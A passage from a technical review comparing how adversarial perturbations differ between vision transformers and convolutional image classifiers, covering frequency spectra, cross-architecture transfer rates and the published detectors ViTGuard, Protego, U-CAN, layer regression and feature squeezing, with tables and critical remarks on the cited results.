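where the sums run over the pixel positions a and b, and u and v count the cycles across the image in each direction. The power spectrum, |R(u, v)|², gives the energy of each wave. Low frequencies correspond to broad, smooth changes and high frequencies to fine detail. In a 224-pixel image, a wave with u = 7 repeats every 32 pixels, while the highest frequency, u = 112, alternates from one pixel to the next.

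The total energy depends only on the Euclidean length of the perturbation:

Σ r(a, b)² = (1/n²) Σ |R(u, v)|²

An ℓ2 budget therefore limits a perturbation's total energy but not how that energy is distributed over frequencies. The distribution matters for detectors that use only the image. Photographs usually have most of their energy at low frequencies, so fine noise should stand out more than a smooth perturbation with the same ℓ2 norm.

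### Frequencies and the patch grid

De Rosa, Guillaro and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Adversarial Robustness of CLIP for AI-generated Image Detection*, measured these spectra on eight classifiers that distinguish photographs from AI-generated images. They averaged the power spectra of 2,000 perturbations for each classifier and attack. Four of the classifiers were convolutional: three versions of ResNet-50 and one ConvNeXt, a more recent design. The other four used vision transformers from CLIP models, which learn to match images with captions. On the convolutional networks, the energy was strongest at medium to high frequencies and roughly equal in all directions. On the transformers, it was concentrated at medium to low frequencies and formed a cross along the horizontal and vertical axes.

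They attribute the cross to the transformer's patches. A ViT first applies the same linear map to each patch separately, so the gradient can change abruptly from one patch to the next. In the simplest case, the perturbation has a constant value across a 16-pixel patch. Relative to its peak, the Fourier magnitude of such a block in one direction is

|sin(16πf) / (16 sin(πf))|

where f is the frequency in cycles per pixel. This is zero at 1/16, 2/16, 3/16 and so on, which corresponds to u = 14, 28, 42 and so on in a 224-pixel image. In two dimensions, the horizontal and vertical factors multiply. Halfway between the first two zeros, the power is about 4.6 percent of the peak if the other frequency is zero, but only 0.2 percent if both frequencies have that value. The energy therefore lies mainly along the two axes. Real perturbations vary within each patch, but De Rosa and colleagues found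 similar regular zeros in the measured spectra.

The frequency of the perturbations also depended on factors other than architecture family. One ResNet-50 kept the usual subsampling in its first layer, which discards fine detail, and attacks on it used lower frequencies than attacks on the other convolutional networks. Stronger data augmentation widened the range of frequencies. Two of the four attacks, which both optimise the perturbation over transformed copies of the image, produced lower frequencies than the other two.

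The results may not apply fully to ordinary classifiers, because generated images often differ from photographs only in faint traces. However, De Rosa and colleagues note that earlier work found the same cross in ordinary image classification. The evidence on frequency is more mixed. *Inference Time Evidences of Adversarial Attacks for Forensic on Transformers* (Lemarchant, Li and colleagues, 2023) summarises two earlier studies. Shao and colleagues found that successful attacks on ViTs needed a wider spread of frequencies. Paul and Chen found that convolutional networks were more vulnerable to high frequencies, but that these also mattered for attacks on ViTs. Both studies suggest that the families differ, but not that they divide cleanly between high and low frequencies.

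### Attack transfer between the families

If the two families respond to different patterns, attacks on one should often fail on the other. Mahmood, Mahmood and Van Dijk (2021), in *On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples*, tested this on ViTs, ordinary ResNets and Big Transfer (BiT) models. BiT models are ResNets pre-trained on a larger dataset, as ViTs usually are. For each pair of networks, Mahmood and colleagues attacked 1,000 images that both classified correctly and reported the highest transfer rate among FGSM, PGD and PGD with momentum. The table shows the percentage of ImageNet adversarial examples made against one network that also fooled the other, with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.062, or about 16/255.

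| Made on | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/16 | BiT-50 | BiT-152 | ResNet-50 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | – | 89.1 | 40.8 | 27.4 | 44.0 | 40.1 |
| ViT-L/16 | 90.9 | – | 40.0 | 26.9 | 43.7 | 40.8 |
| BiT-50 | 9.8 | 8.4 | – | 24.9 | 24.7 | 18.7 |
| BiT-152 | 8.2 | 7.6 | 28.0 | – | 15.1 | 12.0 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.8 | 18.8 | 55.3 | 24.4 | – | 86.7 |
| ResNet-152 | 25.9 | 22.1 | 54.1 | 26.8 | 89.4 | – |

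Adversarial examples transferred much less often between ViTs and ordinary ResNets than within either group, and more often from ViTs to ResNets than from ResNets to ViTs. But the difference between convolution and attention does not explain all of these results. Examples made on BiT-50 fooled ResNet-50 less often than examples made on ViT-B/16 did, although BiT-50 and ResNet-50 are both convolutional. On CIFAR-10, examples made on ViT-L/16 fooled BiT-50 42.5 percent of the time but ResNet-56 only 13.0 percent. Pre-training may account for part of this pattern, since the ViTs and BiT models were pre-trained and the ordinary ResNets were not.

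De Rosa and colleagues also found that attacks transferred poorly between families, with success rates below 46 percent at the smaller of their two main budgets. Among the convolutional networks, attacks transferred well between ConvNeXt and the two ResNet-50s without early subsampling, but poorly from these three to the ResNet-50 that had it. The first layer affected transfer more than the type of backbone did.

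Newer attacks transfer between families considerably more often. In *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) ran more than a hundred attacks in one framework. The next table gives success rates for examples made on ResNet-50 with a perturbation budget of 16/255, close to the one Mahmood and colleagues used in their ImageNet tests.

| Attack | VGG-16 | ViT | Swin |
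|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM (repeated FGSM) | 36.5% | 7.5% | 15.7% |
| MI-FGSM (adds momentum) | 57.9% | 14.5% | 28.1% |
| MEF | 95.3% | 68.4% | 88.3% |
| OPS | 98.8% | 90.6% | 96.3% |

MEF searches for perturbations around which the loss stays high, so that a small difference between two networks is less likely to make the attack fail. OPS combines gradients from many transformed and randomly perturbed versions of the image. With the same architectures and budget, changing the attack raised ResNet-50-to-ViT transfer from 7.5 to 90.6 percent. Low transfer is therefore partly due to the limitations of the older attacks.

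The way the source network was trained also affects how well adversarial examples transfer. *Defense That Attacks* (Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa, 2025) applied adversarial training to 36 architectures and ran transfer tests from four small networks to eight larger ones. Against ordinary targets, examples from ordinary sources reduced average accuracy to 33 percent, and examples from adversarially trained sources reduced it to 27 percent. Against adversarially trained targets, average accuracy fell to 48 percent with ordinary sources and 13 percent with adversarially trained sources. Adversarially trained sources also produced stronger attacks between convolutional networks and ViTs, in both directions.

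Awad and colleagues suggest that adversarial training makes networks rely on shared features, such as an object's shape, instead of fine texture. They support this with maps of the pixels that most influenced a DenseNet121's predictions. The ordinary version relied on an ostrich's feathers and the background, while the adversarially trained version relied on the bird's head, body and legs. This is plausible, but a few maps can't rule out other explanations.

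### What low transfer implies for detection

Low transfer helps a detector that compares the labels of two networks. In tests by Mahmood and colleagues, only 26.3 percent of the ImageNet examples made on a 512-pixel ViT-L/16 fooled BiT-152. The two networks would therefore have disagreed on at least 73.7 percent of the examples that fooled the ViT, revealing the attack.

An attacker who knows about both networks can remove most of this advantage. Mahmood and colleagues designed the self-attention blended gradient attack (SAGA), which adds weighted gradients from the two networks and multiplies the transformer's gradient by its attention map. They tested it against a defense that picks one of the two networks at random for each image. The attack had a 91.8 percent success rate on ImageNet, which implies that at least 84 percent of the images fooled both networks. Images that fool both families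 are therefore common within the budget, even though attacks on one network seldom find them. A detector that compares the networks' labels could still catch an image if the two wrong labels differ.

Low transfer implies much less for a detector that examines only one network, because a perturbation that fools no other network may still add enough fine noise to detect easily.

### ViTGuard

Transformers provide some internal signals that convolutional networks lack. Sun, Nwodo and colleagues (2024), in *ViTGuard*, use two of them in a detector that works as follows:

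1. It hides a random half of the image's patches and passes the rest to a masked autoencoder, a transformer that has learned from clean images to fill in missing patches.
2. It puts the predicted patches into the gaps, which produces a reconstructed image x′ that is half original and half predicted.
3. It runs the target ViT on both x and x′ and compares their attention maps or their class tokens at a chosen layer.
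4. It flags the image if the distance between the two exceeds a threshold.

Reconstructing a clean image should change the network's internal state only a little. Reconstructing an attacked image should change it more, because the reconstruction removes the perturbation from half of the image and should therefore remove some of the attack's effect.

The class token is an extra vector that a ViT processes along with the patches and uses for the final classification. To measure how much each patch contributes to it, ViTGuard uses attention rollout. If Wₗ is the matrix of attention weights in layer l, and I is the identity matrix, then

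Aₗ = ½Wₗ + ½I and Ãₗ = AₗÃₗ₋₁

The identity matrix represents the shortcut around each attention layer, and the product tracks contributions through successive layers. The detector uses the class token's row of Ãₗ. Suppose that in the first layer the class token gives a weight of 0.2 to itself and weights of 0.6 and 0.2 to two patches. Its row is then (0.6, 0.3, 0.1). If the row for the reconstructed image is (0.6, 0.1, 0.3), the Euclidean distance between the two rows is 0.28. The second version of ViTGuard instead measures the distance between the class-token vectors. A joint version flags an image if either distance is too large.

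Sun and colleagues evaluated ViTGuard only on attacks that had changed a correct label to a wrong one. The table gives ROC-AUC for a ViT with 16-pixel patches on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 64-pixel images in 200 classes. SGM examples come from a PGD-based attack on a ResNet. Patch-Fool makes unrestricted changes to a few patches, four of 196 in this test. The GAN detector reconstructs the image with a different type of generative network and compares the classifier's probabilities for the original and the reconstruction.

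| Attack | ViTGuard, attention | ViTGuard, class token | GAN | LID | Scene statistics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 0.995 | 1.000 | 0.985 | 0.831 | 0.786 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 0.942 | 0.989 | 0.992 | 0.683 | 0.578 |
| SGM | 0.909 | 0.963 | 0.906 | 0.725 | 0.829 |
| Patch-Fool | 0.994 | 0.780 | 0.971 | 0.686 | 0.529 |

The attention version did well on Patch-Fool, which deliberately manipulates attention. To test whether the internal signals helped, Sun and colleagues kept the same autoencoder but compared output probabilities instead. The signals helped on PGD, where ROC-AUC fell to at most 0.897 without them, but not on every attack. Output probabilities did slightly better than attention on the Carlini-Wagner attack (0.946 against 0.942) and better than the class token on Patch-Fool (0.828 against 0.780).

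Both versions of ViTGuard detected SGM examples, which were made on a ResNet and transferred to the ViT, less well than PGD examples made on the ViT itself. The scene-statistics detector, which uses only the image, detected the SGM examples slightly better than the PGD ones. On a ViT with 32-pixel patches, the ROC-AUC of ViTGuard's class-token version fell from 1.000 for PGD to 0.755 for SGM. It also fell, to 0.889 and 0.922, for two attacks made on another transformer, so the convolutional source may explain only part of the drop for SGM.

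ViTGuard's autoencoder is trained only on clean images, but choosing which layer's attention maps to use for detection still requires adversarial images. Sun and colleagues chose the layer that best detected FGSM, which was the last layer for the two CIFAR datasets and the second for Tiny-ImageNet. No single layer was best for every attack.

The attention signal also varied between transformers. On CaiT, a variant that adds the class token only in its later layers, the attention version's ROC-AUC fell to between 0.69 and 0.79 on four attacks. The class-token version still scored between 0.90 and 1.00. Swin has no class token, so neither version applies to it without changes. Convolutional networks have no attention map, but many average their final features into a single vector that serves a similar purpose to the class token. Applying the same reconstruction test to that vector would show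 whether the class token's advantage is specific to transformers.

### Protego

In *PROTEGO*, Wu, Pan and colleagues (2025) train a detector directly on a transformer's features. They run clean and attacked images through the network and extract the encoder's output for the class token, which combines information from all the patches through attention. They then train a single linear layer to separate the clean features from the attacked ones. They also draw attention maps to show how attacks shift the network's focus, but the detector does not take these maps as input.

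They tested Protego on ImageNet with three transformers. BIM is the iterative attack from the LID experiments, and MIM is PGD with momentum.

| Attack | ViT-B/16 | ViT-B/32 | DeiT-Tiny |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 0.998 | 0.967 | 1.000 |
| FGSM | 1.000 | 0.997 | 1.000 |
| BIM | 0.990 | 0.925 | 1.000 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 0.979 | 0.955 | 0.999 |
| MIM | 0.991 | 0.981 | 0.990 |
| Patch-Fool | 0.994 | 0.931 | 0.950 |

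The paper's abstract reports ROC-AUC values above 0.95 for all six attacks, but two of the ViT-B/32 values are lower than 0.95. ViT-B/32 had lower values than ViT-B/16 on every attack. The two networks differ mainly in patch size, so detectability can vary within an architecture family as well as between families.

Protego did much better than LID, but the comparison may be unreliable because three of the LID values for ViT-B/32 on ImageNet (0.7468, 0.8902 and 0.6310) are identical to those that Sun and colleagues had reported for the same attacks on Tiny-ImageNet. Independent measurements on different datasets would be unlikely to agree to four decimal places. Protego's scores show that a linear rule can separate the features of clean images from those of familiar attacks, but Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the detector does not transfer well between models.

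### When internal signals reveal little

The earlier study by Lemarchant and colleagues found that internal features separated clean from attacked images less well than inputs and outputs did. It compared four kinds of measurement on 10,000 ImageNet images, mainly using ViT-S/16 and T2T-ViT, a transformer with a more convolution-like first stage:

- the ratio of high-frequency to low-frequency energy in the image
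- the entropy of the output probabilities, −Σ pₖ log pₖ, which is high when the network spreads its probability over many classes
- the average distance over which each attention head combines information
- the similarity between the features of different layers, measured on small batches of images

They measured overlap with the Bhattacharyya coefficient, Σ √(hᵢh′ᵢ), where hᵢ and h′ᵢ are the shares of clean and attacked images in histogram bin i. A value of 1 means the histograms are identical. For two normal distributions with the same spread, a coefficient of 0.97 corresponds to a ROC-AUC of about 0.64, and 0.85 to about 0.79.

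For the largest perturbation, FGSM with ε = 0.062, the summary of attention distances gave a coefficient of 0.97 on both networks. Selecting the most responsive attention head after the fact lowered the coefficient to 0.85 on ViT-S/16 but only to 0.96 on T2T-ViT. For the Carlini-Wagner attack and most of the PGD attacks, even the selected heads gave coefficients that rounded to 1.00.

The inputs and outputs were more promising but still had limits. The frequency ratio changed noticeably only under the two FGSM attacks. Lemarchant and colleagues interpret its shift towards 1 as a sign of extra low-frequency energy, which is correct only if the ratio for clean images was above 1. Entropy was useful mainly on T2T-ViT, and they could not explain why. All the signals depended more on the size of the perturbation than on whether the attack succeeded. PGD with ε = 0.01 reduced the accuracy of ViT-S/16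 to 6.5 percent, further than FGSM with ε = 0.062 did, but left much weaker traces.

This doesn't contradict the results for ViTGuard and Protego, which were tested against PGD attacks with larger budgets. ViTGuard's budget on Tiny-ImageNet was 0.06 and Protego's was 0.0625, at least six times the largest that Lemarchant and colleagues used for PGD. High ROC-AUC values at those budgets do not show that either detector would catch the smaller attacks.

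The detectors also use internal features differently. Lemarchant and colleagues compared each image's attention distances with the average for clean images, while ViTGuard compares an image with its own reconstruction. Suppose an attack shifts an internal measurement by 2, and that measurement has a standard deviation of 10 across clean images. A detector using that measurement would have a ROC-AUC of only 0.56. If the difference between a clean image and its reconstruction has a standard deviation of 1, and the attack shifts that difference by 2, the ROC-AUC rises to 0.92. Protego can also gain by learning which features matter instead of weighting them equally.

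### Fair comparisons between the families

Much of this evidence compares architectures that were also trained differently. De Rosa and colleagues compared transformers pre-trained with CLIP to convolutional networks pre-trained on ImageNet. The patch grid can explain the cross in the transformers' spectra, but their lower frequencies could come from either the architecture or the pre-training. In the 2023 study, the ViTs were trained on JFT-300M, a very large image collection, while the T2T-ViTs were trained only on ImageNet, which may be why the T2T-ViTs' entropy behaved differently. Awad and colleagues adversarially trained all their models on ImageNet, but used different optimisers, schedules and image cropping for the convolutional networks and the transformers.

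Input size can change both transfer and detection. When Mahmood and colleagues tested ViT-L/16 at two image sizes, 64.5 percent of the adversarial examples made on the 224-pixel version fooled the 512-pixel version, and 43.4 percent transferred in the other direction. Both rates are well below the transfer rate of roughly 90 percent between ViT-L/16 and ViT-B/16 at the same size.

Resizing may also have made attacks easier to detect in the ViTGuard experiments. Sun and colleagues enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 to 224 pixels, so the finest detail, which repeated every two pixels in the original, repeated every 14 in the enlarged version. If the attack changes individual pixels after resizing, it adds much finer detail than the enlarged photograph contains. This could explain why the scene-statistics detector had a ROC-AUC of 0.976 for PGD on CIFAR-10 with ε = 0.03, but only 0.786 on Tiny-ImageNet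 with twice the budget. A ResNet that takes CIFAR images at their original size would not give the detector this advantage.

The networks also differ in how they scale pixel values. Some take values between −1 and 1, where a perturbation of 1 corresponds to about 128 brightness steps, so Awad and colleagues added a preprocessing layer to every network that lacked one.

The choice of images also affects comparisons. Mahmood and colleagues used only images that both networks in a pair classified correctly, so the images may have differed between pairs. Awad and colleagues used the same 2,000 images throughout and reported the target's accuracy after the attack, which also reflects errors the target would have made without the attack. Without an attack, their adversarially trained ViT-Base/16 was 68 percent accurate and their MobileNetV3-Large 59 percent. An attack that halved each model's accuracy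 would leave them at 34 and 29 percent, and MobileNetV3-Large would wrongly appear more vulnerable.

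## Experiments with one detector on several architectures

One way to compare architectures is to fit the same detection method separately to each network, using that network's own features and attacks aimed at it. Any gap in the results then comes from the network, the attack or the quality of the fit, and not from applying a detector to another network's features. Several studies since 2018 have done this, and they disagree about which architectures are easiest to protect.

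### Mahalanobis distances and class scores

In 2018, Kimin Lee and colleagues introduced a detector that measures how unusual an image's features are for its class. According to Mizrahi, Lapid and Sipper (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain*, it treats the features of each class as a multivariate normal distribution. If z is the image's feature vector, μ is the class average and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much the features vary and how they vary together, the squared Mahalanobis distance is

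(z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

Suppose two unrelated features have standard deviations of 1 and 0.1. If an image differs from the class average by 0.5 on one feature alone, its squared distance is 0.25 for the first feature and 25 for the second. Multiplying all the features by a constant also rescales the covariance matrix Σ, so the distance stays the same, which helps when networks have features of different scales. A logistic regression, trained on clean and attacked images, then combines the distances from several layers. Each new network therefore needs its own averages, covariances and attacked images.

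In *Learning to Detect Adversarial Examples Based on Class Scores*, Uelwer, Michels and De Candido (2021) trained a support vector machine (SVM), which can separate two groups with a curved boundary, to distinguish clean images from their attacked versions using only the image classifier's output scores. An earlier detector by Kwon and colleagues used a single threshold on the gap between the two highest scores. On a CIFAR-10 VGG-19, that threshold correctly identified 90 percent of images as clean or attacked for Carlini-Wagner attacks and 85 percent for BIM, but only 67 percent when the test included both attacks. The SVM reached 90 percent on the mixture. The threshold probably did worse there because Carlini-Wagner images have unusually small gaps and BIM images unusually large ones, with clean images in between.

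Averaged over four attacks, the SVM's accuracy was 91.8 percent on VGG-19, 88.0 percent on ResNet-18 and 87.2 percent on GoogLeNet. VGG-19's higher average came from FGSM and BIM. On Carlini-Wagner images, the SVM was least accurate on VGG-19, at 90.1 percent.

VGG-19's lead may be due to its larger perturbations, which gave the detector bigger changes to find. Uelwer and colleagues tuned FGSM and BIM to have about the same success rate on each network, which required perturbations of very different sizes. For FGSM, the average Euclidean length was 17.6 on VGG-19, 2.7 on ResNet-18 and 0.26 on GoogLeNet. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a length of 17.6 means that each value typically changed by about a third of that range. For BIM, the perturbations on VGG-19 were 186 times as long as those on GoogLeNet.

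### Predicting late features from early ones

To change the label, a small perturbation has to grow as it passes through the network. *Detecting Adversarial Examples* (Mumcu and Yilmaz, 2024) uses this idea in a detector called layer regression. For each classifier, the detector joins part of the output from each of three early or middle layers into one vector. A small neural network with two hidden layers, trained only on clean images, predicts the classifier's final feature vector from this combined vector. The detection score is the mean squared error of the prediction.

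For example, suppose a clean image has final features (3, 1) and the small network predicts (2.8, 1.1), giving a score of 0.025. An attack that barely changes the early layers might move the prediction only to (2.7, 1.2) while moving the true final features to (1, 3), which raises the score to about 3.1.

Mumcu and Yilmaz also offer a proof that an attack changes the last layer's output more than the first layer's, but the result cannot hold for every network. In a ReLU network, multiplying the first layer's weights and biases by ten and dividing the second layer's weights by ten leaves every prediction the same but makes the change at the first layer ten times as large. The claim is more convincing as an observation about trained networks. When they attacked a ResNet-50 with PGD and divided each change by the size of the features, the change was larger at the last layer than at the first.

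The detector was fitted to three convolutional networks (VGG-19, ResNet-50 and Inception V3) and three transformers (ViT, DeiT and LeViT). DeiT is a version of ViT designed to train on less data, and LeViT combines attention with convolutional layers. Each network was tested against seven attacks, including PGD, BIM and ANDA, a 2024 attack designed to transfer well between networks. The detector's average ROC-AUC was at least 0.92 for every network on both ImageNet and CIFAR-100.

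The ranking of the networks changed with the dataset. DeiT was the easiest to protect on ImageNet (0.996) and the hardest on CIFAR-100 (0.925). Inception V3 was the hardest on ImageNet (0.965) and the easiest on CIFAR-100, where its average rounds to 1.000. On ImageNet, the transformers averaged 0.989 and the convolutional networks 0.977. The order reversed on CIFAR-100, where the transformers averaged 0.949 and the convolutional networks 0.992, which a fixed property of either family would not explain.

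The choice of layers had a larger effect than the choice of network. With PGD images on the CIFAR-100 DeiT, the detector's ROC-AUC depended on which attention layers supplied the early features:

| Layers used | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|
| First | 0.697 |
| Fifth, sixth and seventh | 0.867 |
| Eighth, thirteenth and seventeenth | 0.751 |
| Last | 0.567 |

The best and worst layer choices differ by 0.30, about four times the gap between the easiest and hardest networks on CIFAR-100. The final features are hard to predict from very early layers, while the attack has already changed the features in late layers. Mumcu and Yilmaz used the fifth to seventh layers for DeiT in their main CIFAR-100 results. Those results report the same value of 0.867 for PGD, so they seem to have chosen the layers using the test images. For the CIFAR-100 ViT, they used the eighth, thirteenth and seventeenth layers, the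 combination that did worse on DeiT. A different choice might raise ViT's score too, so part of the gap between networks could reflect how well each detector was tuned.

### Reconstructing early features from late ones

Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025), in *A Few Large Shifts*, made the prediction in the opposite direction. They assume that an attack causes a large shift at only a few layers and leaves the others nearly undisturbed. For each layer k in a chosen range, a small network learns from clean images to reconstruct that layer's features from the final ones. If eₖ is the squared reconstruction error at layer k, the recovery score is

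(log N − H) · log(average eₖ)

where N is the number of layers, and H is the entropy of the errors after a softmax has turned them into shares. The first factor is zero when all the errors are equal and close to log N when one layer dominates.

The recovery score depends on the scale of a network's features. When the average error is below 1, its logarithm is negative, so concentrating the error in one layer lowers the score instead of raising it. Features ten times as large have squared errors a hundred times as large, which could turn an average error of 0.5 into 50 and make its logarithm positive. The same disturbance could therefore raise the score on one network and lower it on another.

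A second score compares how much an image's output and internal features change when the image is transformed. Yun and colleagues train a few transformations that disturb a clean image's features but hardly affect its predicted probabilities, then apply them to each new image. An attacked image close to the decision boundary should show a large change in output for a modest change in features.

To combine the two scores, Yun and colleagues convert each to its percentile among the clean scores, then to the corresponding standard normal value, and add the squares of the two values. Unusually low scores then count as suspicious as well as unusually high ones, so the detector can still catch attacks on a network where they lower a score instead of raising it. When attacks do raise the score, however, squaring makes them harder to detect. With clean scores from N(0, 1) and attacked scores from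 N(2, 1), it lowers the detection rate from 64 to 52 percent at a 5 percent false positive rate.

The table shows the ROC-AUC for the three attacks that Yun and colleagues ran on both networks. They used a different dataset for each network.

| Score | Network and dataset | FGSM | PGD | Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery | ResNet-110, CIFAR-10 | 0.999 | 0.969 | 1.000 |
| Recovery | DenseNet-121, ImageNet | 0.943 | 1.000 | 0.922 |
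| Output layer | ResNet-110, CIFAR-10 | 0.975 | 0.986 | 0.971 |
| Output layer | DenseNet-121, ImageNet | 0.962 | 0.979 | 0.941 |
| Combined | ResNet-110, CIFAR-10 | 0.999 | 0.994 | 0.999 |
| Combined | DenseNet-121, ImageNet | 0.976 | 1.000 | 0.912 |

With the recovery score, PGD was the hardest of the three attacks to detect on ResNet-110 and the easiest on DenseNet-121. Attacks may therefore disturb different layers in different networks, but these results cannot separate the effect of the architecture from that of the dataset. When Yun and colleagues increased the attack budget on ResNet-110, the recovery score improved and the output-layer score got worse. They interpret this as the disturbance shifting from the output to the intermediate layers.

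Another detector, deep k-nearest neighbours (DKNN), checks whether an image's neighbours at each layer belong to the class that the network predicts. In the same tests, its ROC-AUC was higher on DenseNet-121 than on ResNet-110 for all three attacks; for PGD, it was 0.78 compared with 0.51. The combined score, by contrast, was lower on DenseNet-121 for two of the three attacks.

### U-CAN

Mizrahi and colleagues' detector, U-CAN, changes the features before testing them. It attaches a small block to each of 12 to 16 layers of a trained classifier without changing the classifier itself. The block reduces the number of channels, averages over positions in the image and scales the result to length 1, so every image becomes a point on a sphere. Each class has a learned centre on the sphere.

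The blocks learn from clean images through a loss called ArcFace, which comes from face recognition. If θᵧ is the angle between the image's point and the centre of its correct class, and θⱼ is the angle to the centre of another class, the loss is

−log [exp(s · cos(θᵧ + m)) / (exp(s · cos(θᵧ + m)) + Σⱼ≠ᵧ exp(s · cos θⱼ))]

where s is a scale and m is a margin. Suppose a point lies 40 degrees from the correct centre and 60 degrees from the nearest wrong one. Their cosines are 0.77 and 0.50, so the point is already on the right side. With a margin of 0.5 radians, or about 29 degrees, the loss treats the first cosine as 0.36, and training continues to pull the point towards its own centre. This leaves wide gaps between the classes, where an attacked image should stand out as it moves from one class towards another.

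U-CAN then passes the new features to an existing detector, either DKNN or deep neural rejection (DNR). DNR trains an SVM on each of several layers and another SVM to combine their outputs, and rejects an image when those outputs conflict. Mizrahi and colleagues chose the layers by how well they separated the classes on clean validation images, so the choice did not depend on any attack.

Their experiment is also the best controlled of this group. They started ResNet-50, VGG-16 and ViT-B/16 from ImageNet weights and trained each one separately on three datasets for 250 epochs: CIFAR-10, a collection of mammal photographs in 45 classes, and six classes from ImageNet. They then attacked all nine classifiers with PGD, Carlini-Wagner and AutoAttack, using ℓ∞ budgets of 8/255 and 16/255.

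They report the F1 score, which combines precision P with recall R, another name for the true positive rate:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

On a test set with equal numbers of clean and attacked images, a detector that catches 90 percent of attacks and flags 10 percent of clean images has an F1 score of 90 percent. Flagging every image gives 67 percent, so a detector that scores near that level is barely more useful than one that flags everything. Mizrahi and colleagues chose the threshold with the highest F1 for each combination of attack, budget, network and dataset. A defender who didn't know the attack would not have this advantage.

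U-CAN with DNR averaged 96.1 percent on ViT-B/16, 89.8 percent on ResNet-50 and 84.5 percent on VGG-16, and the order was the same on all three datasets. Without U-CAN, DNR averaged 88.1 percent on ResNet-50, 80.0 percent on VGG-16 and only 66.8 percent on ViT-B/16. The classifiers and attacks were the same in both cases, so the features of ViT-B/16 must have contained evidence of the attacks that DNR could not use on its own. DNR's low score on the transformer therefore comes from the pairing of detector and network, and doesn't show that attacks on the transformer leave little trace.

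### Differences between networks and between attacks

The table compares the effects of network and attack in the four studies. The second-to-last column gives the gap between the networks with the highest and lowest averages, and the last column gives the same gap for attacks. The gaps come from unrounded averages, and ROC-AUC is on a scale of 0 to 100. Because the studies used different measures, the gaps are not directly comparable across rows.

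| Study | Dataset and measure | Average for each network | Gap between networks | Gap between attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mumcu and Yilmaz | ImageNet, ROC-AUC | DeiT 99.6, VGG-19 99.1, ViT 99.0, LeViT 98.1, ResNet-50 97.4, Inception V3 96.5 | 3.1 | 4.0 |
| Mumcu and Yilmaz | CIFAR-100, ROC-AUC | Inception V3 100.0, VGG-19 99.8, ResNet-50 97.9, LeViT 97.0, ViT 95.2, DeiT 92.5 | 7.4 | 4.3 |
| Mizrahi and colleagues, U-CAN with DNR | Three datasets, F1 | ViT-B/16 96.1, ResNet-50 89.8, VGG-16 84.5 | 11.6 | 8.6 |
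| Yun and colleagues, combined score | CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, ROC-AUC | ResNet-110 99.7, DenseNet-121 96.3 | 3.4 | 4.1 |
| Uelwer and colleagues | CIFAR-10, accuracy | VGG-19 91.8, ResNet-18 88.0, GoogLeNet 87.2 | 4.5 | 19.1 |

The attack mattered more in three rows and the network in two, so neither effect is consistently larger. The largest gap, 19.1 points in the class-score study, is partly due to FGSM. Uelwer and colleagues tuned that attack to succeed only about half the time, so their detector had to recognise perturbed images that the network still classified correctly. Its average accuracy on FGSM was 77 percent.

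Averages also hide how much the effects of architecture and attack depend on each other. For U-CAN with DNR, the gap between the best and worst networks was 5 percentage points on PGD, 14 on Carlini-Wagner and 16 on AutoAttack. ResNet-50 and VGG-16 were almost equal on PGD, at 93.6 and 93.7 percent, but on AutoAttack ResNet-50 scored 86.4 percent and VGG-16 scored 78.6 percent. With PGD alone, the two convolutional networks would have appeared equally easy to protect.

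### Feature squeezing

Weilin Xu, David Evans and Yanjun Qi introduced feature squeezing in 2017. If p(x) is the list of probabilities for image x and d(x) is the blurred or coarsened image, the detection score is

δ = ‖p(x) − p(d(x))‖₁

This is the sum of the absolute changes in probability, which ranges from 0 to 2. The detector flags the image if δ is above a threshold.

Squeezing can remove a perturbation by reducing brightness values to four bits. Four bits allow 16 levels, which are 17 steps apart on the usual scale of 0 to 255. Values of 100 and 103 both round to 102, so an attack that added 3 to 100 has no effect after squeezing. But 110 rounds to 102 and 113 rounds to 119, so squeezing turns that change of 3 into a change of 17. The method works when it removes enough of the perturbation to change an attacked image's probabilities more than a clean image's.

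Mumcu and Yilmaz included feature squeezing in their comparison. Averaging their results over the seven attacks gives these ROC-AUC values:

| Network | ImageNet | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| Inception V3 | 0.24 | 0.34 |
| ViT | 0.89 | 0.24 |
| DeiT | 0.81 | 0.29 |
| LeViT | 0.57 | 0.87 |

On all three convolutional networks, squeezing usually changed the output less for attacked images than for clean ones, the opposite of what the detector assumes. This is probably because the attacks, which all take many steps, had pushed the images deep into the wrong class. On the CIFAR-100 VGG-19, reversing the score would give a ROC-AUC of 0.97. On ViT and DeiT, squeezing changed the output more for attacked images than for clean ones on ImageNet but less on CIFAR-100, so the architecture alone does not determine the direction.

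Mizrahi and colleagues also tested feature squeezing and found the same order on their ImageNet classes, with ViT-B/16 first, ResNet-50 second and VGG-16 last. The VGG-16 figures need caution because some F1 scores are as low as 2.7 percent, although flagging every image would give about 67 percent. The threshold search must have left out thresholds low enough to do this, and the resulting near-zero scores exaggerate U-CAN's average lead over feature squeezing and several other detectors.

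### Depthwise-separable networks

MobileNet and EfficientNet are depthwise-separable networks, which split each convolution in two. Mukta, Sanjida and colleagues (2026) claim in *Preprocessing Failure and Adversarial Detection in Depthwise-Separable Edge Vision Systems* that this design makes attacks harder to undo but easier to detect. They tested ResNet-50, MobileNetV2 and EfficientNetB0 on 500 small ImageNet photographs that all three networks classified correctly. They attacked the networks only with FGSM, with ε between 0.001 and 0.1.

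They first tested whether simplifying an attacked image restores its correct label, using blurring, JPEG compression, median filtering, fewer brightness levels, resizing, and blurring followed by JPEG compression. At ε = 0.001, the best method restored the label of 52.23 percent of attacked images on ResNet-50, 25.99 percent on MobileNetV2 and 0.60 percent on EfficientNetB0. These percentages match 246 of 471, 118 of 454 and 3 of 500 images, so they appear to cover only successful attacks.

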